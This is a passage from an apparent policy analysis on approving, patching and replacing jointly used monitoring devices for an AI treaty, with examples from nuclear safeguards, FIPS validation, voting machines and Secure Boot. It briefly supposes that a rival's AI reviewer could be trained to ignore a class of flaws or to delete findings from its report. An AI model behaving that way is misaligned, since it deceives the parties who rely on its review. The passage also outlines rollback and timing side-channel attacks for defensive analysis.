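Field tests can be slower still. More computing would not shorten a trial of fixed length, such as the IAEA's 90-day headquarters test. At a secret facility, the host would also decide when to allow a test and what data could leave the building. If the device behaved oddly, its designers might have to diagnose the problem without seeing the measurements.

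A standard formula from computer science, Amdahl's law, shows how much these steps matter:

new approval time = old approval time × [(1 − f) + f ÷ k]

The time AI saves depends on how much of the approval process it can speed up and how much faster that work becomes. Suppose approval takes four years and half of that is analysis. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, approval still takes 2.2 years. Even instant analysis would leave two years. If analysis took up 90% of the time, the same tenfold gain would reduce approval to about nine months. Nobody has published a breakdown of approval time that would show which share is closer to the truth.

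An adversary searching firmware for flaws spends most of its effort on analysis, so it gets nearly the full benefit if AI makes analysis ten times faster. An adversary that relies on side channels or physical attacks benefits less because it has slow laboratory work of its own.

A long service life adds more risk than a long approval cycle, so AI helps the defence more by reducing the number of flaws in the device than by getting it installed sooner.

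### When neither side trusts the other's AI

A state has little reason to accept a clean report from its rival's AI reviewer. The rival could have trained the model to ignore a certain kind of flaw or deleted a finding from the report. Each side would therefore run its own model on its own computers, and neither could see everything the other found.

This gives both sides a reason to hide flaws they find. A host could save one that would let it falsify readings, and a monitoring party could save one that exposes the host's secrets. Both sides still have this incentive after the device enters service.

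Suppose a design has five usable flaws, and each side's AI has an independent 90% chance of finding each one. If both sides report everything they find, there is about a 5% chance that at least one flaw goes unreported, and neither side would know about it. If the monitoring party reports everything but the host reports nothing, there is about a 38% chance that the host enters the treaty with a flaw only it knows about. That chance falls if both AIs tend to find the same flaws, because the monitoring party would then report most of the flaws the host was hiding.

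As a model for international collaboration, Brotz suggests that one organization develop equipment while another develops the inspection methods, with blind tests between them. Each side could test the other's reviewers by planting flaws in a practice design and seeing whether the reviewers reported them. This would measure skill but not honesty, since a reviewer could report every planted flaw and still hide a real one.

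Machine-checked proofs avoid part of this problem because nobody has to trust whoever wrote them. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), Philipp shows how this works with a small example. Suppose x and y can each be true or false, and someone claims that these four statements cannot all hold:

1. x is true or y is true.
2. x is true or y is false.
3. x is false or y is true.
4. x is false or y is false.

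If x is false, statement 1 requires y to be true and statement 2 requires it to be false. So x must be true. But then statement 3 requires y to be true and statement 4 requires it to be false. The claim is therefore correct.

In a security analysis, the statements might describe a device and a successful attack on it, so a contradiction would mean that the attack is impossible. There could be millions of statements, and a complex program might have to do a huge search to find the contradiction. But the program can record the steps that led to it, and a checker only has to follow them. Because the checker does no searching, it can be small enough for people to inspect.

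The host's AI could therefore write the proof, and the monitoring party could check it with software it had written itself. The host would check the monitoring party's proofs the same way. Neither side would have to show the other its checker, so a forger would have to get a false proof past a program it had never seen.

That precaution is worthwhile because proof checkers can have flaws too. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents have found vulnerabilities in the checker for Lean, a widely used proof language. Lean's developers responded by shipping four more checkers. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent, meaning it cannot accept a contradiction. The developers then had AI translate it into another programming language, because the same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both versions. Philipp found errors in three proof checkers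 and in five of the solvers that search for contradictions. Some of the solvers reported contradictions that did not exist, which an analyst could mistake for proof that a device is safe.

Philipp also attacked the project's own system with planted defects. The proved checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforced the surrounding rules failed in six places, which Philipp then repaired. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) likewise advises running some tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it. Treaty partners would have to agree on the surrounding rules as well as the checker.

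Each side could still hide what it knows about gaps in the specification. Suppose a host's AI finds that the specification for a network tap sets no limit on the timing of packets. The host could say nothing, supply a valid proof that both checkers would accept, and later send messages by varying that timing. But both sides could read the specification, so the monitoring party's AI would have a fair chance of finding the gap too.

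### When approval could keep pace

Approval has the best chance of keeping up with attack when the device's logic is small enough to specify completely. A network tap with fixed logic and a single function might qualify. The parties could write the specification while they negotiate the requirements, and develop the proof alongside the design. Late changes would then take less work. Each time Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed the xv6 operating system and recompiled it, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours. Rebuilding and checking everything takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, so each side could repeat the whole check on the day a design became final.

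The parties would also have to do the slow work before they needed it. They could choose a simple processor, approve a mathematical model of it, and test real chips against that model. They could order spare parts to dismantle and agree on test sites before the design was finished. Reviewers could keep searching until installation for flaws the proof does not cover, so that their tools would be no older than the adversary's when the device entered service.

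The clusters that re-run declared AI work would be much harder to approve this way, because nobody has produced a comparable proof for a full set of AI chips and the software that runs them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a possible compromise, a design meant to protect AI models from the most capable states. The design divides the data centre into separate parts and uses data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction, and formally verified rules for communication between the parts. Treaty partners could try to prove that such boundaries hold even if the machines inside them have flaws. That could limit what a compromised machine leaks, but it would not stop the machine from reporting a false match.

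## Disclosing and patching flaws in a jointly approved device

No review is likely to find every flaw in a device that runs a lot of software, so people will keep finding flaws after the device enters service. A treaty party that finds a flaw in a monitoring device may gain more by keeping it secret than by reporting it, whereas someone who finds one in a commercial product usually wants the maker to fix it.

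### Who gains from silence

As during approval, the host would like to keep flaws that falsify readings, and the monitoring party would like to keep flaws that leak the host's secrets. For most serious flaws, then, one party wants a fix, and the flaw stays secret only until that party finds it. Both sides need to keep searching for as long as the device is in service.

The incentives are different when two states monitor each other with the same device. A state that can falsify readings at its own sites has to worry that its rival can do the same. Keeping the flaw secret pays if:

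G > p × L + q × F

G is what the state gains by using the flaw, and L is what it loses if its rival uses the flaw. p is the chance that the rival knows of the flaw or will find it, q is the chance that the state is caught hiding it, and F is the penalty if caught.

Nobody has measured these quantities, but the formula shows which of them a disclosure rule has to change. If there is no penalty and a state would gain as much from its own cheating (G) as it would lose from its rival's (L), it does better by keeping the flaw secret unless the rival is certain to find it. If L is instead three times G, the state should report the flaw once the probability that the rival will find it (p) is above one in three.

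AI probably raises p, because people with similar tools now often find the same flaw within days of each other. That makes reporting more attractive. But a state whose private model is far better than its rival's can expect to find flaws that its rival won't, so it has more reason to keep them secret.

Even a party that wants a flaw fixed may hesitate to report it. If the monitoring party reports a flaw that allows readings to be falsified, the host learns a way to cheat that it could use until every device is fixed. The monitoring party might prefer to say nothing and use other means to watch for cheating, especially if repairs take a year.

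### Rules for disclosure

| Disclosure rule | What it would need in order to hold |
|---|---|
| Each party reports every flaw to the other immediately | A way to show that a party hid a flaw, and some protection until the fix arrives |
| Each party reports to a neutral coordinator, who keeps the details secret until a fix is ready | A coordinator that both parties trust and neither can infiltrate |
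| The finder lodges a dated commitment immediately and reveals the details later | A reward for lodging it or a penalty for failing to |
| Outside researchers attack spare copies for a reward | A design that both parties will publish, and rewards that can compete with secret buyers |

A duty to report every known flaw is the simplest rule but the hardest to enforce, because knowing about a flaw leaves no trace for inspectors to find. Using a flaw may leave evidence, so it would be easier to punish a treaty partner for using a flaw than for hiding one. Partners could also promise not to treat a reported flaw as a sign of bad faith.

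A coordinator could keep the host from learning about a flaw too early, but commercial experience suggests that coordinators are better at keeping flaws secret than at getting them fixed. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, describes in *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash* (2026) a debugging tool that many computer makers leave in their firmware and that an attacker can use to get around Secure Boot. It told most of the affected or possibly affected suppliers in April 2026 and published the flaw five months later, when it still listed the status of 16 of the 22 suppliers as unknown. Unlike these companies, a treaty host might have a reason to want the flaw left unfixed.

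A party that finds a flaw could lodge a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint of the finding. This would let it prove later that it knew of the flaw on a certain date, without revealing the flaw now. The commitment could settle a dispute over who found the flaw first, and a reward for the earliest finder would give both sides a reason to lodge one. It would not help with flaws for which a party chose never to lodge a commitment.

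Paying outside researchers looks more promising because it depends less on either party's honesty. The more people search, the more likely someone is to report a flaw that a party is hiding. Publishing the design also gives away less than it seems to, since designers already assume the adversary knows everything except the passwords and keys. Publication could still help other states that want to disrupt the treaty, and researchers might sell their best findings to a government instead of reporting them.

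### Why a patch reopens approval

Once both parties know of a flaw, they have to decide whether to change a device they have already approved. Haddal and colleagues want a new vulnerability review after any modification because an adversary could use the change to gain access. Even a one-line correction usually changes the compiled program, so it no longer matches the golden copy. Reviewers then have to establish a new golden copy, which means repeating at least part of the slow functional comparison.

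Installing the patch is also slow. Under the joint-use rules that Tolk and Zendel set out in 2009, the IAEA must approve and install every upgrade and software patch. The equipment stays under seal, and the other party cannot open it unless the IAEA is present. These rules stop a plant operator from loading altered software and calling it a patch, but they also require someone from the agency to attend to every device. If inspectors installed patches only on their usual visits, about 90 days apart for unattended equipment, some devices would wait three months after approval. A treaty between two powers would add a second approver with its own interests.

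In the meantime, the parties have no safe choice. They can leave a known flaw in the device, or patch it quickly and run code that nobody has fully reviewed. Any device that accepts patches also gives an attacker a possible way to load new software.

Haddal and colleagues describe several ways to abuse updates. An insider could alter one on the supplier's network, or an attacker could redirect a download to a fake website, and the equipment's owner might not notice. They recommend checking each update against a hash that arrives separately, for example by post or telephone, and keeping a printed record of the hash. The check would expose an update altered in transit, but not one that its author sabotaged before calculating the hash.

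Attackers can also use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. In the case of the debugging tool, the manufacturer GIGABYTE planned to release its fix before July 14, eight weeks before CERT/CC's notice. Anyone who compared the old and new firmware could have found the flaw and then tried to exploit it on other makers' machines. Treaty partners could not prevent this by keeping the patch secret, because the host has to review it. The host would know of the flaw by the time the review began and could exploit it until inspectors had patched the last device.

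### The queue for approved cryptography

US government agencies face a milder version of this dilemma. The cryptographic modules they buy (hardware or software that encrypts and signs data) are supposed to meet a standard called FIPS 140-3. Independent laboratories test the modules, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) validates the results jointly with a Canadian agency.

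If a company patches a validated module, the patched version is not validated, even though the flawed original is. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016), last updated in December 2026, still strongly recommends patching. The company should then quickly have a laboratory test the new version and submit it for expedited approval.

Under the faster route described in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025), the company may change only what is needed to correct the published flaw. The laboratory confirms that nothing else has changed, tests the parts the fix affects, and runs a set of standard tests on the module. Once NIST approves the new version, the old one normally loses its validation. NIST may make an exception if the company shows that users can avoid the flaw by following certain rules.

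Ordinary validation is slow. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reports that the 30 most recent validations took an average of 348 days. The backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, even though NIST's Information Technology Laboratory had lost about 89 employees in a year. Reviewers traditionally read hundreds of pages for each product, many of them not searchable by computer. NIST wants to cut validation to days, and Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) describe a project to automate more of it.

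The queue has shortened since then. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) records 295 modules in process on June 28, while NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) shows 182 on November 24. The totals do not show how much of this 38% fall came from faster reviews and how much from fewer applications. NIST is not responsible for all of the delay, because dozens of the modules on the November list were waiting for a laboratory to respond to reviewers' comments.

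A simple model shows what such delays would mean for a treaty device. It assumes that flaws come to light at random, at a constant average rate, and that each takes the same time to repair:

share of time with a known, unrepaired flaw = 1 − exp(−n × w)

Here n is the average number of flaws discovered per year, and w is the time in years from a flaw's discovery to its repair on every device. If one flaw is discovered every two years and repair takes 348 days, the device has a known, unrepaired flaw about 38% of the time. Cutting the repair time to 30 days lowers this to 4%. Having a tenth as many flaws would lower it to about 5% even with the 348-day delay, so a simpler design helps almost as much as an emergency procedure.

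NIST's advice to patch first suits an agency that trusts its supplier. A treaty party has less reason for that trust, because its rival might have written the patch or pressured the company that did. The rule that an emergency patch may fix only the flaw would suit treaty equipment better. Reviewers would have few changes to check, and they would have reason to reject the patch if it changed anything else.

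### Certified voting machines

Voting machines are a closer match in some ways. Rival parties have to accept their results, an attacker may get physical access, and officials cannot freely change the software after certification. Even a minor change to a certified system's hardware, documentation or data needs a test laboratory's endorsement and approval from the US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), according to the EAC's *Engineering Change Orders* (2025). Larger changes need testing.

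The state of Georgia has left a known flaw in its Dominion voting machines unrepaired for more than five years. Researchers filed a report on the machines' vulnerabilities under court seal in July 2021 (Princeton CITP, 2023). The court later let them share it with the federal cybersecurity agency, which confirmed the vulnerabilities in June 2022. Dominion then produced updated software, but Georgia decided not to install it until after the 2024 presidential election. The researchers warned that this delay would give attackers another 18 months to prepare.

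The machines still had not received the update after the election. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Dominion had issued patches but state legislators had provided no money to install them. In August, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia passed on election upgrades* (2026) reported that the software patch would cost $15 million and that the secretary of state's office had not asked for the money that year.

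Attackers have had plenty of opportunity to study the system. After the 2020 election, local officials allowed technicians hired by allies of Donald Trump to copy the software, and the code later appeared online. An attacker would still need physical access to a machine, and there is no evidence that anyone has tampered with the machines or manipulated results. That lack of evidence does not show how hard an attack would be for a treaty host, which would have years of access to the building.

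After Dominion produced the fix, Georgia delayed installing it because of the state's timetable and a lack of money. A faster laboratory would not have solved either problem. Treaty partners could avoid a similar delay by paying for installation in advance and setting a deadline that does not depend on a new political decision.

New certification standards take even longer to have an effect. The EAC adopted its current standard, VVSG 2.0, in February 2021. An EAC presentation (2026) shows that the first system passed in July 2025, nearly four and a half years later, and the second in November. The EAC's *The Road to Widespread Deployment of VVSG 2.0 Certified Voting Systems* (2026) adds that states must then certify the equipment themselves, buy it, connect it to their other systems and train people to use it. Connecticut Public's *Replacing aging U.S. voting equipment will take years and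 billions of dollars* (2026) reports that the Bipartisan Policy Center estimates that replacing all the country's voting systems would cost about $2.71 billion, and that the standard may not be in use everywhere until the 2040s.

Part of the reason is that old approvals do not expire. The new standard will not cause the EAC to decertify any system, and local governments may still buy systems that meet only older standards. This spares them a huge bill, but the weaker equipment keeps its official standing.

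### Old versions that remain valid

A patch protects a device only if the device stops accepting the version it replaced. Otherwise, a host could mount a rollback attack by reinstalling the flawed version after an inspection, cheating, and restoring the patched version before the next one. The old software would still have a genuine signature, since both parties had once approved it.

ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (July 2026) showed how badly disclosing and patching flaws can go wrong. Secure Boot checks each start-up program against a list of approved signatures and a list of forbidden ones. To support Linux, Microsoft signs a small program called a shim, which checks the rest of the start-up software using the Linux supplier's own key, so the supplier can update that software without asking Microsoft to sign every new version.

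The security company ESET found 11 old shims that Microsoft had signed and never revoked. Some approved dozens of other programs, many with well-known flaws. An attacker could copy an old shim and one of those programs onto a computer that had never used either, then start unapproved software with Secure Boot still switched on. *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot* (Schneier, 2026) relays the judgement that Secure Boot had been trivial to bypass for 13 of its 14 years.

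This did not require discovering a new flaw. The shims' developers had fixed one of the errors about ten years earlier, but old copies still contained it. Secure Boot continued to accept those copies after the certificate behind their signatures expired in June 2026, because it ignores expiry dates. Microsoft had to revoke the shims explicitly, which it did 113 days after ESET reported them.

Revocation also has practical limits. Computers typically set aside only 32 kilobytes for the list of forbidden software, and a single incident in 2020 used up about 10 of them. The industry therefore started revoking by version, which takes much less space. Each program carries a number that rises with every security fix, and the shim blocks any program whose number is too low. But shims older than version 15.3 don't enforce this rule, so an attacker can get around it by starting with one of those.

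ESET says nobody can reliably tell how many old shims are still valid, because Microsoft's signing process had no public record before 2017. Correcting the software and revoking the old version are separate jobs. For a related flaw in other signed start-up programs, Sarvepalli (2026) advises administrators to install the corrected software and then check that the forbidden list has been updated.

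A monitoring device could avoid most of these problems. The parties would approve only a few versions over the device's life, so they could keep a complete record and set the device to accept only the current one. A counter that can only go up would record the oldest version the device may run. The counter and the code that checks it would have to be in a part of the device that patches cannot replace, or an attacker could roll back the check too.

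Because this protection blocks old software, it also prevents a device from returning to the last good version if a patch turns out to be faulty. The parties would then have to approve another patch or replace the device. They should therefore test a patch on a few devices before raising the minimum version on all of them.

### Making patches easier to approve

Dividing the device into a fixed core and a replaceable outer part can limit the work. The core checks updates, enforces the minimum version and controls what information can leave the device. The outer part handles more complicated tasks, such as reading different network formats. If reviewers can show that the core will contain any misbehaviour by the outer part, they can patch the outer part without reviewing the whole device again.

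Secure Boot's shims are a version of this idea, and they did make Linux updates faster. They also show the risk of letting the small trusted part approve too much. In a monitoring device, the core should limit what every outer program can do, even one with valid signatures. Such limits protect secrecy more easily than accuracy. A core could stop the outer part from sending more than a short fingerprint, but it might not be able to verify that the fingerprint was of the right data. A flaw in the core would probably mean replacing the device. The non-programmable taps that some designers prefer have no outer part to patch.

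Reproducible builds would remove another slow step, the functional comparison of source code with the compiled program. Engineers specify the compiler, its settings and everything else that affects the result, so that the same source code always produces exactly the same program. Each party can then compile the approved source on its own computers and compare hashes, and reviewers can concentrate on the lines that changed. They still have to decide whether those lines are safe, and a hidden flaw in the compiler could mislead both parties. Machine-checked proofs about the compiled program would help with the compiler risk, and AI can now repair such proofs within hours after a change.

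With dual signatures, the device accepts an update only if both parties have signed it. Neither party can install a malicious update alone, even if it controls the supplier or the network, but either can block a repair. A host that benefits from a flaw could keep asking for more time to study the patch, and it would be hard to prove that it was stalling. A lost key would also block repairs, so the parties would need to deposit replacement keys in advance.

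The treaty could discourage delay by adopting a rule like NIST's for old versions. After an agreed period, say 30 days after a serious flaw is confirmed, readings from an unpatched device would no longer count as evidence of compliance. The host would then have to accept the patch or allow more intrusive checks, such as extra visits. If the flaw leaked the host's secrets, the host could disconnect the device after the same period but would have to accept those checks instead. This would give each side a reason to finish the review, though it would not motivate a host that already wanted to leave the treaty.

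Tolk and Zendel's rules already allow compensating measures when shared equipment falls short of the requirements, but the parties agree on them case by case. Reaching agreement could take too long once a host knows how to exploit a flaw. An emergency procedure should specify in advance the substitute checks, who reviews the patch and how quickly, and who pays to install it.

The parties would also have to stop each other from using emergencies to get poorly reviewed code into the device. A state could report a real but minor flaw and offer a patch that contained a hidden switch. One safeguard would be to limit emergency patches to removing or restricting functions, and to require full review for any patch that added one. Turning off network start-up, for example, would have protected a device against the EDK II flaw without adding much new code.

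### Replaceable cryptography

Cryptography can become insecure even if the device's software has no mistakes. Monitoring devices use digital signatures to prove where readings came from, hashes to reveal changes to records, and encryption to protect data in transit. All of these rely on mathematical problems thought to be too hard to solve, but that judgement can change during a device's service life. In 2017, Haddal and colleagues advised against the hash method SHA-1 because researchers had recently produced two different inputs with the same hash.

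Governments are replacing older cryptographic methods such as RSA, which a large quantum computer could break. According to CyberScoop, the United States plans to formally deprecate RSA and similar methods by 2030, but as of early 2026 NIST had only recently tested its first module that uses the newer kind of cryptography. A device approved in 2027 for ten years of service would remain in use for seven years after that deadline.

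Many of the replacements are based on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given position is easy in two dimensions but seems extremely hard in hundreds. The most widely used systems rely on structured lattices, whose repeating patterns allow shorter keys but may also give an attacker something to exploit.

The main US standards of this kind are ML-KEM, for agreeing on encryption keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. Nobody has proved that the underlying problems are hard, so confidence in the standards rests largely on how long experts have tried and failed to break them.

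A faster algorithm for lattice problems would not necessarily break these standards. It might solve only some structured-lattice problems, or run only on a quantum computer. Its speed would also matter. The number of steps in a quasi-polynomial algorithm, for example, grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than exponentially. For a problem of size 1,024, an exponential method might need 2^1024 steps and a quasi-polynomial one 2^100. These figures illustrate the terms and are not estimates of the steps needed to attack a real system.

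A single advance could weaken several structured-lattice methods at once, so a device should not depend on lattices alone for a decade. Staying with RSA is also unsafe, because a large quantum computer might be built while the device is still in service.

A monitoring device could instead sign every report with two methods that rely on different mathematics, such as ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that relies only on hashes. The monitoring party would accept a report only if both signatures were valid, so a forger would have to break both methods. SLH-DSA signatures are about 8 to 50 kilobytes long, compared with 2 to 5 for ML-DSA, but that matters little for a device that sends an occasional report.

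If one method failed, the parties could switch it off and rely on the other while they reviewed a replacement. Because they would have approved both methods at the start, this would fit the rule that emergency patches only remove functions. The switch would need both parties' signatures and protection against rollback, or an attacker could re-enable the broken method and disable the sound one.

Replacing a device's encryption does not protect data it has already sent. A monitoring party could store encrypted messages that it was not meant to read and wait for someone to break the encryption. A host with secrets to protect for decades should therefore limit what the device sends.

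## Replacing devices and designs on a schedule

Some flaws are in the hardware and can't be patched, and some patches would take too long to approve. The parties could instead replace the device, either when a problem appears or on a fixed schedule. "Replacement" can mean three practices, each of which protects against a different threat.

| Practice | Threat it answers | What it leaves in place |
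|---|---|---|
| Swapping a unit for another of the same design | Tampering with the unit in service | Everything the adversary has learned about the design |
| Choosing at random which copy to use | Tampering prepared before installation | Any flaw that every copy contains |
| Moving to a new design | A flaw in the design itself | Flaws in parts that both designs share |

White, Parada and colleagues (2024), Sandia researchers developing a new seal for nuclear safeguards, give separate reasons in *Puck Passive Loop Seal* for replacing individual seals and whole designs. They explain that the longer a seal stays in the field, the more time an adversary has to plan an attack on it or exploit a container they have already opened. A weakness in a design affects every seal of that type, and an adversary can exploit it for as long as the design stays in use. But the IAEA has used its standard metal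 seal for more than 45 years. Enders, Baird and colleagues say in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* that replacing it is a significant challenge, because a new seal has to balance cost, security and ease of use and be acceptable to the organizations that share it.

### Swapping units

Replacing a device removes any tampering with it, as long as the new device isn't compromised too. Replacement also lets inspectors examine the old device. The IAEA examines its metal seals this way, checking their identifying scratch patterns at headquarters after inspectors remove them.

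A device that has handled secrets is harder to take away. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, says that the monitoring party can no longer pick equipment for laboratory tests once that equipment has measured a sensitive item. A network tap that had processed a host's traffic would raise the same problem, unless the host was sure that the tap retained no data when switched off.

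An experiment at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory gives some idea of what regular replacement can achieve. Okhravi, Riordan and Carter (2014), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Dynamic Platform Techniques as a Defensive Mechanism*, moved an application between computers with different operating systems every 40 to 60 seconds. The attacker won by keeping control of the application for a set time. When the team wiped each computer before reusing it, an attacker who needed more than 60 seconds of control never won, even when attacking every 20 seconds on average.

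Installing a clean unit is much like wiping a computer, so swaps should work best against cheating that has to last longer than one unit stays in service. A host hiding a months-long training run would have to defeat every new unit almost immediately, because a few days of honest readings might expose the run. But a host smuggling out a single file could finish before the next swap.

### Random selection, step by step

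A clean replacement has to come from somewhere, and both parties want to be the last to inspect it in private. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, turn the random selection that Kouzes and Fuller favoured into a full procedure. The host has the last private inspection but does not control which copy goes into use:

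1. The parties develop the device together, and each keeps an identical reference copy.
2. The host certifies several copies for use in its facility.
3. The monitoring party picks one copy at random for use and one or more to take home. Any others stay under joint seal as spares.
4. The monitoring party examines the copies it took home, with as much time and access as it wants.
5. The parties test the chosen copy together at the host's facility.
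6. They use it for the inspection.

If the host alters one of ten copies and the monitoring party picks one for use, the chance that the altered copy goes into use is 10%. The host can raise that chance by altering more copies, but then the monitoring party is more likely to take an altered copy home. The table is based on the assumptions that the monitoring party takes three copies home and that its laboratory always recognizes an altered one.

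| Copies altered, out of ten | Chance that an altered copy goes into use | Chance that the laboratory gets an altered copy | Chance that an altered copy goes into use and the laboratory gets none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 53% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 30% | 71% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 50% | 92% | 6% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The host does best by altering two copies, which gives it about a 13% chance of success and a 53% chance of being caught. If the monitoring party took home only one copy, the host could alter five and succeed 28% of the time. Extra copies to dismantle are therefore worth paying for, at least when the devices are cheap.

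If the host alters one copy, that copy has a 60% chance of being among the six spares and could go into service years later. If the parties eventually used every spare without inspecting any more of them, the chance of using the altered copy at some point would rise from 10% to 70%. The parties should therefore hold a new draw at each replacement, and the monitoring party should take another spare home to inspect.

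The arithmetic also holds only if nobody changes a copy after the draw. The host has to guard the chosen copy from certification until use to be sure it stays safe. The monitoring party has to guard it from the draw until use, and also protect the copies it is taking home. MacArthur and colleagues admit that this is extremely difficult for the monitoring party inside a host's building, and that the procedure can become cumbersome and expensive. They also assume that both parties want the agreement to succeed.

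*Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, a 2010 conference paper by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, had already warned against treating random selection as a panacea. Selecting a copy at random does not by itself authenticate the equipment. It lets the monitoring party examine the copy in its own laboratory, where there is time to reverse-engineer the hardware and software completely, rather than during a short visit to the host's facility. The monitoring party still has to be sure that the copy it left behind has not changed.

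### Why random selection misses a flaw in every copy

If the approved design contains a flaw, all ten copies contain it, so the monitoring party will use a flawed copy whichever one it picks. The laboratory could still find the flaw by searching for ways to defeat the device, but it needs only one copy for that, and choosing the copy at random doesn't help.

Some precautions against tampering make it harder to replace a flawed design. Tolk recommends buying parts anonymously, so that an adversary does not know which ones to sabotage. Where possible, the parties should also buy enough processors and memory chips at the start to last the whole inspection regime, preferably from a single production lot. Inspectors can then compare the parts more easily, and an adversary has fewer deliveries to intercept. But if someone finds a flaw in the processor's design years later, the spares will all have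 it too.

### A new design every year

Only a new design removes a flaw of this kind. In the constant-rate model, four years of approval and ten of service gave a fast adversary (0.5 usable flaws a year) a 99.9% chance of finding at least one. If the parties cut service to one year, the exposure period is still five years:

1 − exp(−0.5 × 5) ≈ 92%

Rotation on this schedule would also be expensive. If a new design entered service every year and each took four years to approve, the parties would always have four designs in approval. Over a decade they would have to approve ten designs instead of one.

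The benefit depends on the host's goal. The table compares one design used for ten years with ten designs used for a year each. It assumes that the designs share no flaws and that the host searches each at the full rate.

| | One design for ten years | A new design every year |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow adversary (0.05 usable flaws a year)** | | |
| Average share of service time in which the host has a usable flaw | 36% | 20% |
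| Chance that the host has one at some point in the ten years | 50% | 92% |
| **Fast adversary (0.5 usable flaws a year)** | | |
| Average share of service time in which the host has a usable flaw | 97% | 89% |
| Chance that the host has one at some point in the ten years | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

Against a slow adversary, yearly rotation nearly halves the time during which the host can cheat. But it also gives the host ten designs to attack, so the host is more likely to get at least one opportunity to cheat. If the host had to divide a fixed amount of effort among the designs, that probability would stay at about 50%. AI makes a fixed limit on effort less likely, since running the same search on several designs takes little extra labour.

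Okhravi and colleagues measured a similar effect. Three of their five computers were vulnerable to at least one of two real attacks. Adding more kinds of computer made the attacker more likely to win when it needed control for between 60 and 120 seconds, but less likely when it needed longer. An attacker who needs only a moment wins if any of the computers is vulnerable, while one who needs a very long time wins only if all of them are. In their set-up, a randomly chosen computer had a 60% chance of being vulnerable, but three in a row had only a 15% chance of all being vulnerable. The result was so surprising that the researchers first suspected a mistake in their data.

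Design rotation therefore protects a treaty better against a long secret training run than against a single theft or smuggled file.

### When a new design is worth its cost

Researchers at Sandia built a mathematical game to compare the two kinds of replacement. In Jones, Outkin and colleagues (2015), *Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD*, an attacker and a defender compete for control of a system. The defender can make a "take" move, which resembles swapping a unit. This regains control, but the attacker keeps everything it has learned, so the next attack will probably succeed sooner. A "morph" move, which resembles moving to a new design, regains control and also makes that knowledge useless.

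In one example from Jones and colleagues, a morph costs three times as much as a take, and an attacker needs an average of 100 units of time to defeat an unfamiliar system and 10 to defeat a familiar one. The defender's best strategy is to use only morphs, about 43 units apart. If the attacker instead needs an average of 20 units to defeat an unfamiliar system, the best strategy is to use only takes, about 5.5 units apart. Changing one assumption can thus reverse the advice. Jones and colleagues also found many settings in which morphs added no value.

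They caution that practical advice would require real data. Still, the example suggests how AI could weaken the case for new designs. If an AI model can learn an unfamiliar device almost as quickly as it can attack a familiar one, a new design gains the defender little time, and the parties might do better to replace units more often.

One assumption in the game also exaggerates the benefit of new designs. The attacker cannot start work on a new system until the defender switches to it, whereas a treaty host would have been studying the next design throughout its approval.

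### Revealing details late

One remedy is to shorten the time the host can see the design. If the host first saw the important details six months before a one-year service period, the fast adversary's chance of finding a usable flaw would fall from 92% to 53%, and the slow adversary's from 22% to 7%. Keeping the fast adversary's chance below 5% would require limiting the whole exposure period, including service, to about 37 days.

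But the host has to certify the device, and it cannot do so without seeing it first. MacArthur and colleagues want neither side to use "black boxes", and they want documentation detailed enough for an independent party to build the device. Late disclosure therefore leaves less time for honest reviewers as well as for attackers.

The parties could instead approve several versions openly and keep secret only which one is in use. This is a form of moving-target defence, which changes parts of a system so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. It works only if the versions look the same from outside. Sengupta and Chowdhary (2026), in *ε-Indistinguishability in Moving Target Defense*, tested this condition on Amazon's cloud with an attacker that knew all the possible versions and measured only response times.

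One test service combined a web server, a version of the Python programming language and a database, with three options for each, or 27 combinations. An attacker measuring as precisely as the network allowed could narrow the choice to three combinations, and one ten times less precise could narrow it to nine. In another test with four versions of Python, one was about 0.4 milliseconds slower than the rest, which was enough to identify it.

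Random delays offer little protection, because an attacker can average them out. If individual measurements vary by σ, an attacker who takes n of them can detect a difference of roughly:

σ ÷ √n

Sengupta and Chowdhary observed network timing variation of about 0.1 milliseconds. With that much variation, an attacker who took one measurement a second for a day could detect timing differences of roughly 0.0003 milliseconds. Sengupta and Chowdhary recommend switching versions before an attacker can collect that many measurements. A treaty host could also measure power use and radio emissions, so it would probably identify a version that stayed in place for months.

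### Changing the device while it runs

Some systems change far faster than people could replace equipment. Morpheus, a processor from the University of Michigan, encrypts and reshuffles information that attackers usually need, such as where a program's code is in memory. It keeps doing this while the program runs, so any location an attacker discovers soon becomes useless.

In 2020, DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid outside researchers to attack Morpheus and several other secure processors over three months. More than 500 took part, and none defeated Morpheus, according to the University of Michigan's *DARPA pitted 500+ hackers against this computer chip. The chip won* (2021). Dark Reading's *Processor Morphs Its Architecture to Make Hacking Really Hard* reports that reshuffling every 100 milliseconds slowed the processor by up to 10%, and that the tested version, which reshuffled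 at intervals of seconds, slowed by less than 2%.

The participants attacked remotely, however, so they could not open the machine or probe its wiring. The test also took place before AI models could find and exploit serious flaws by themselves. Finally, reshuffling memory does not protect against a hidden switch, because a program written to report false passes will do so wherever it is in memory.

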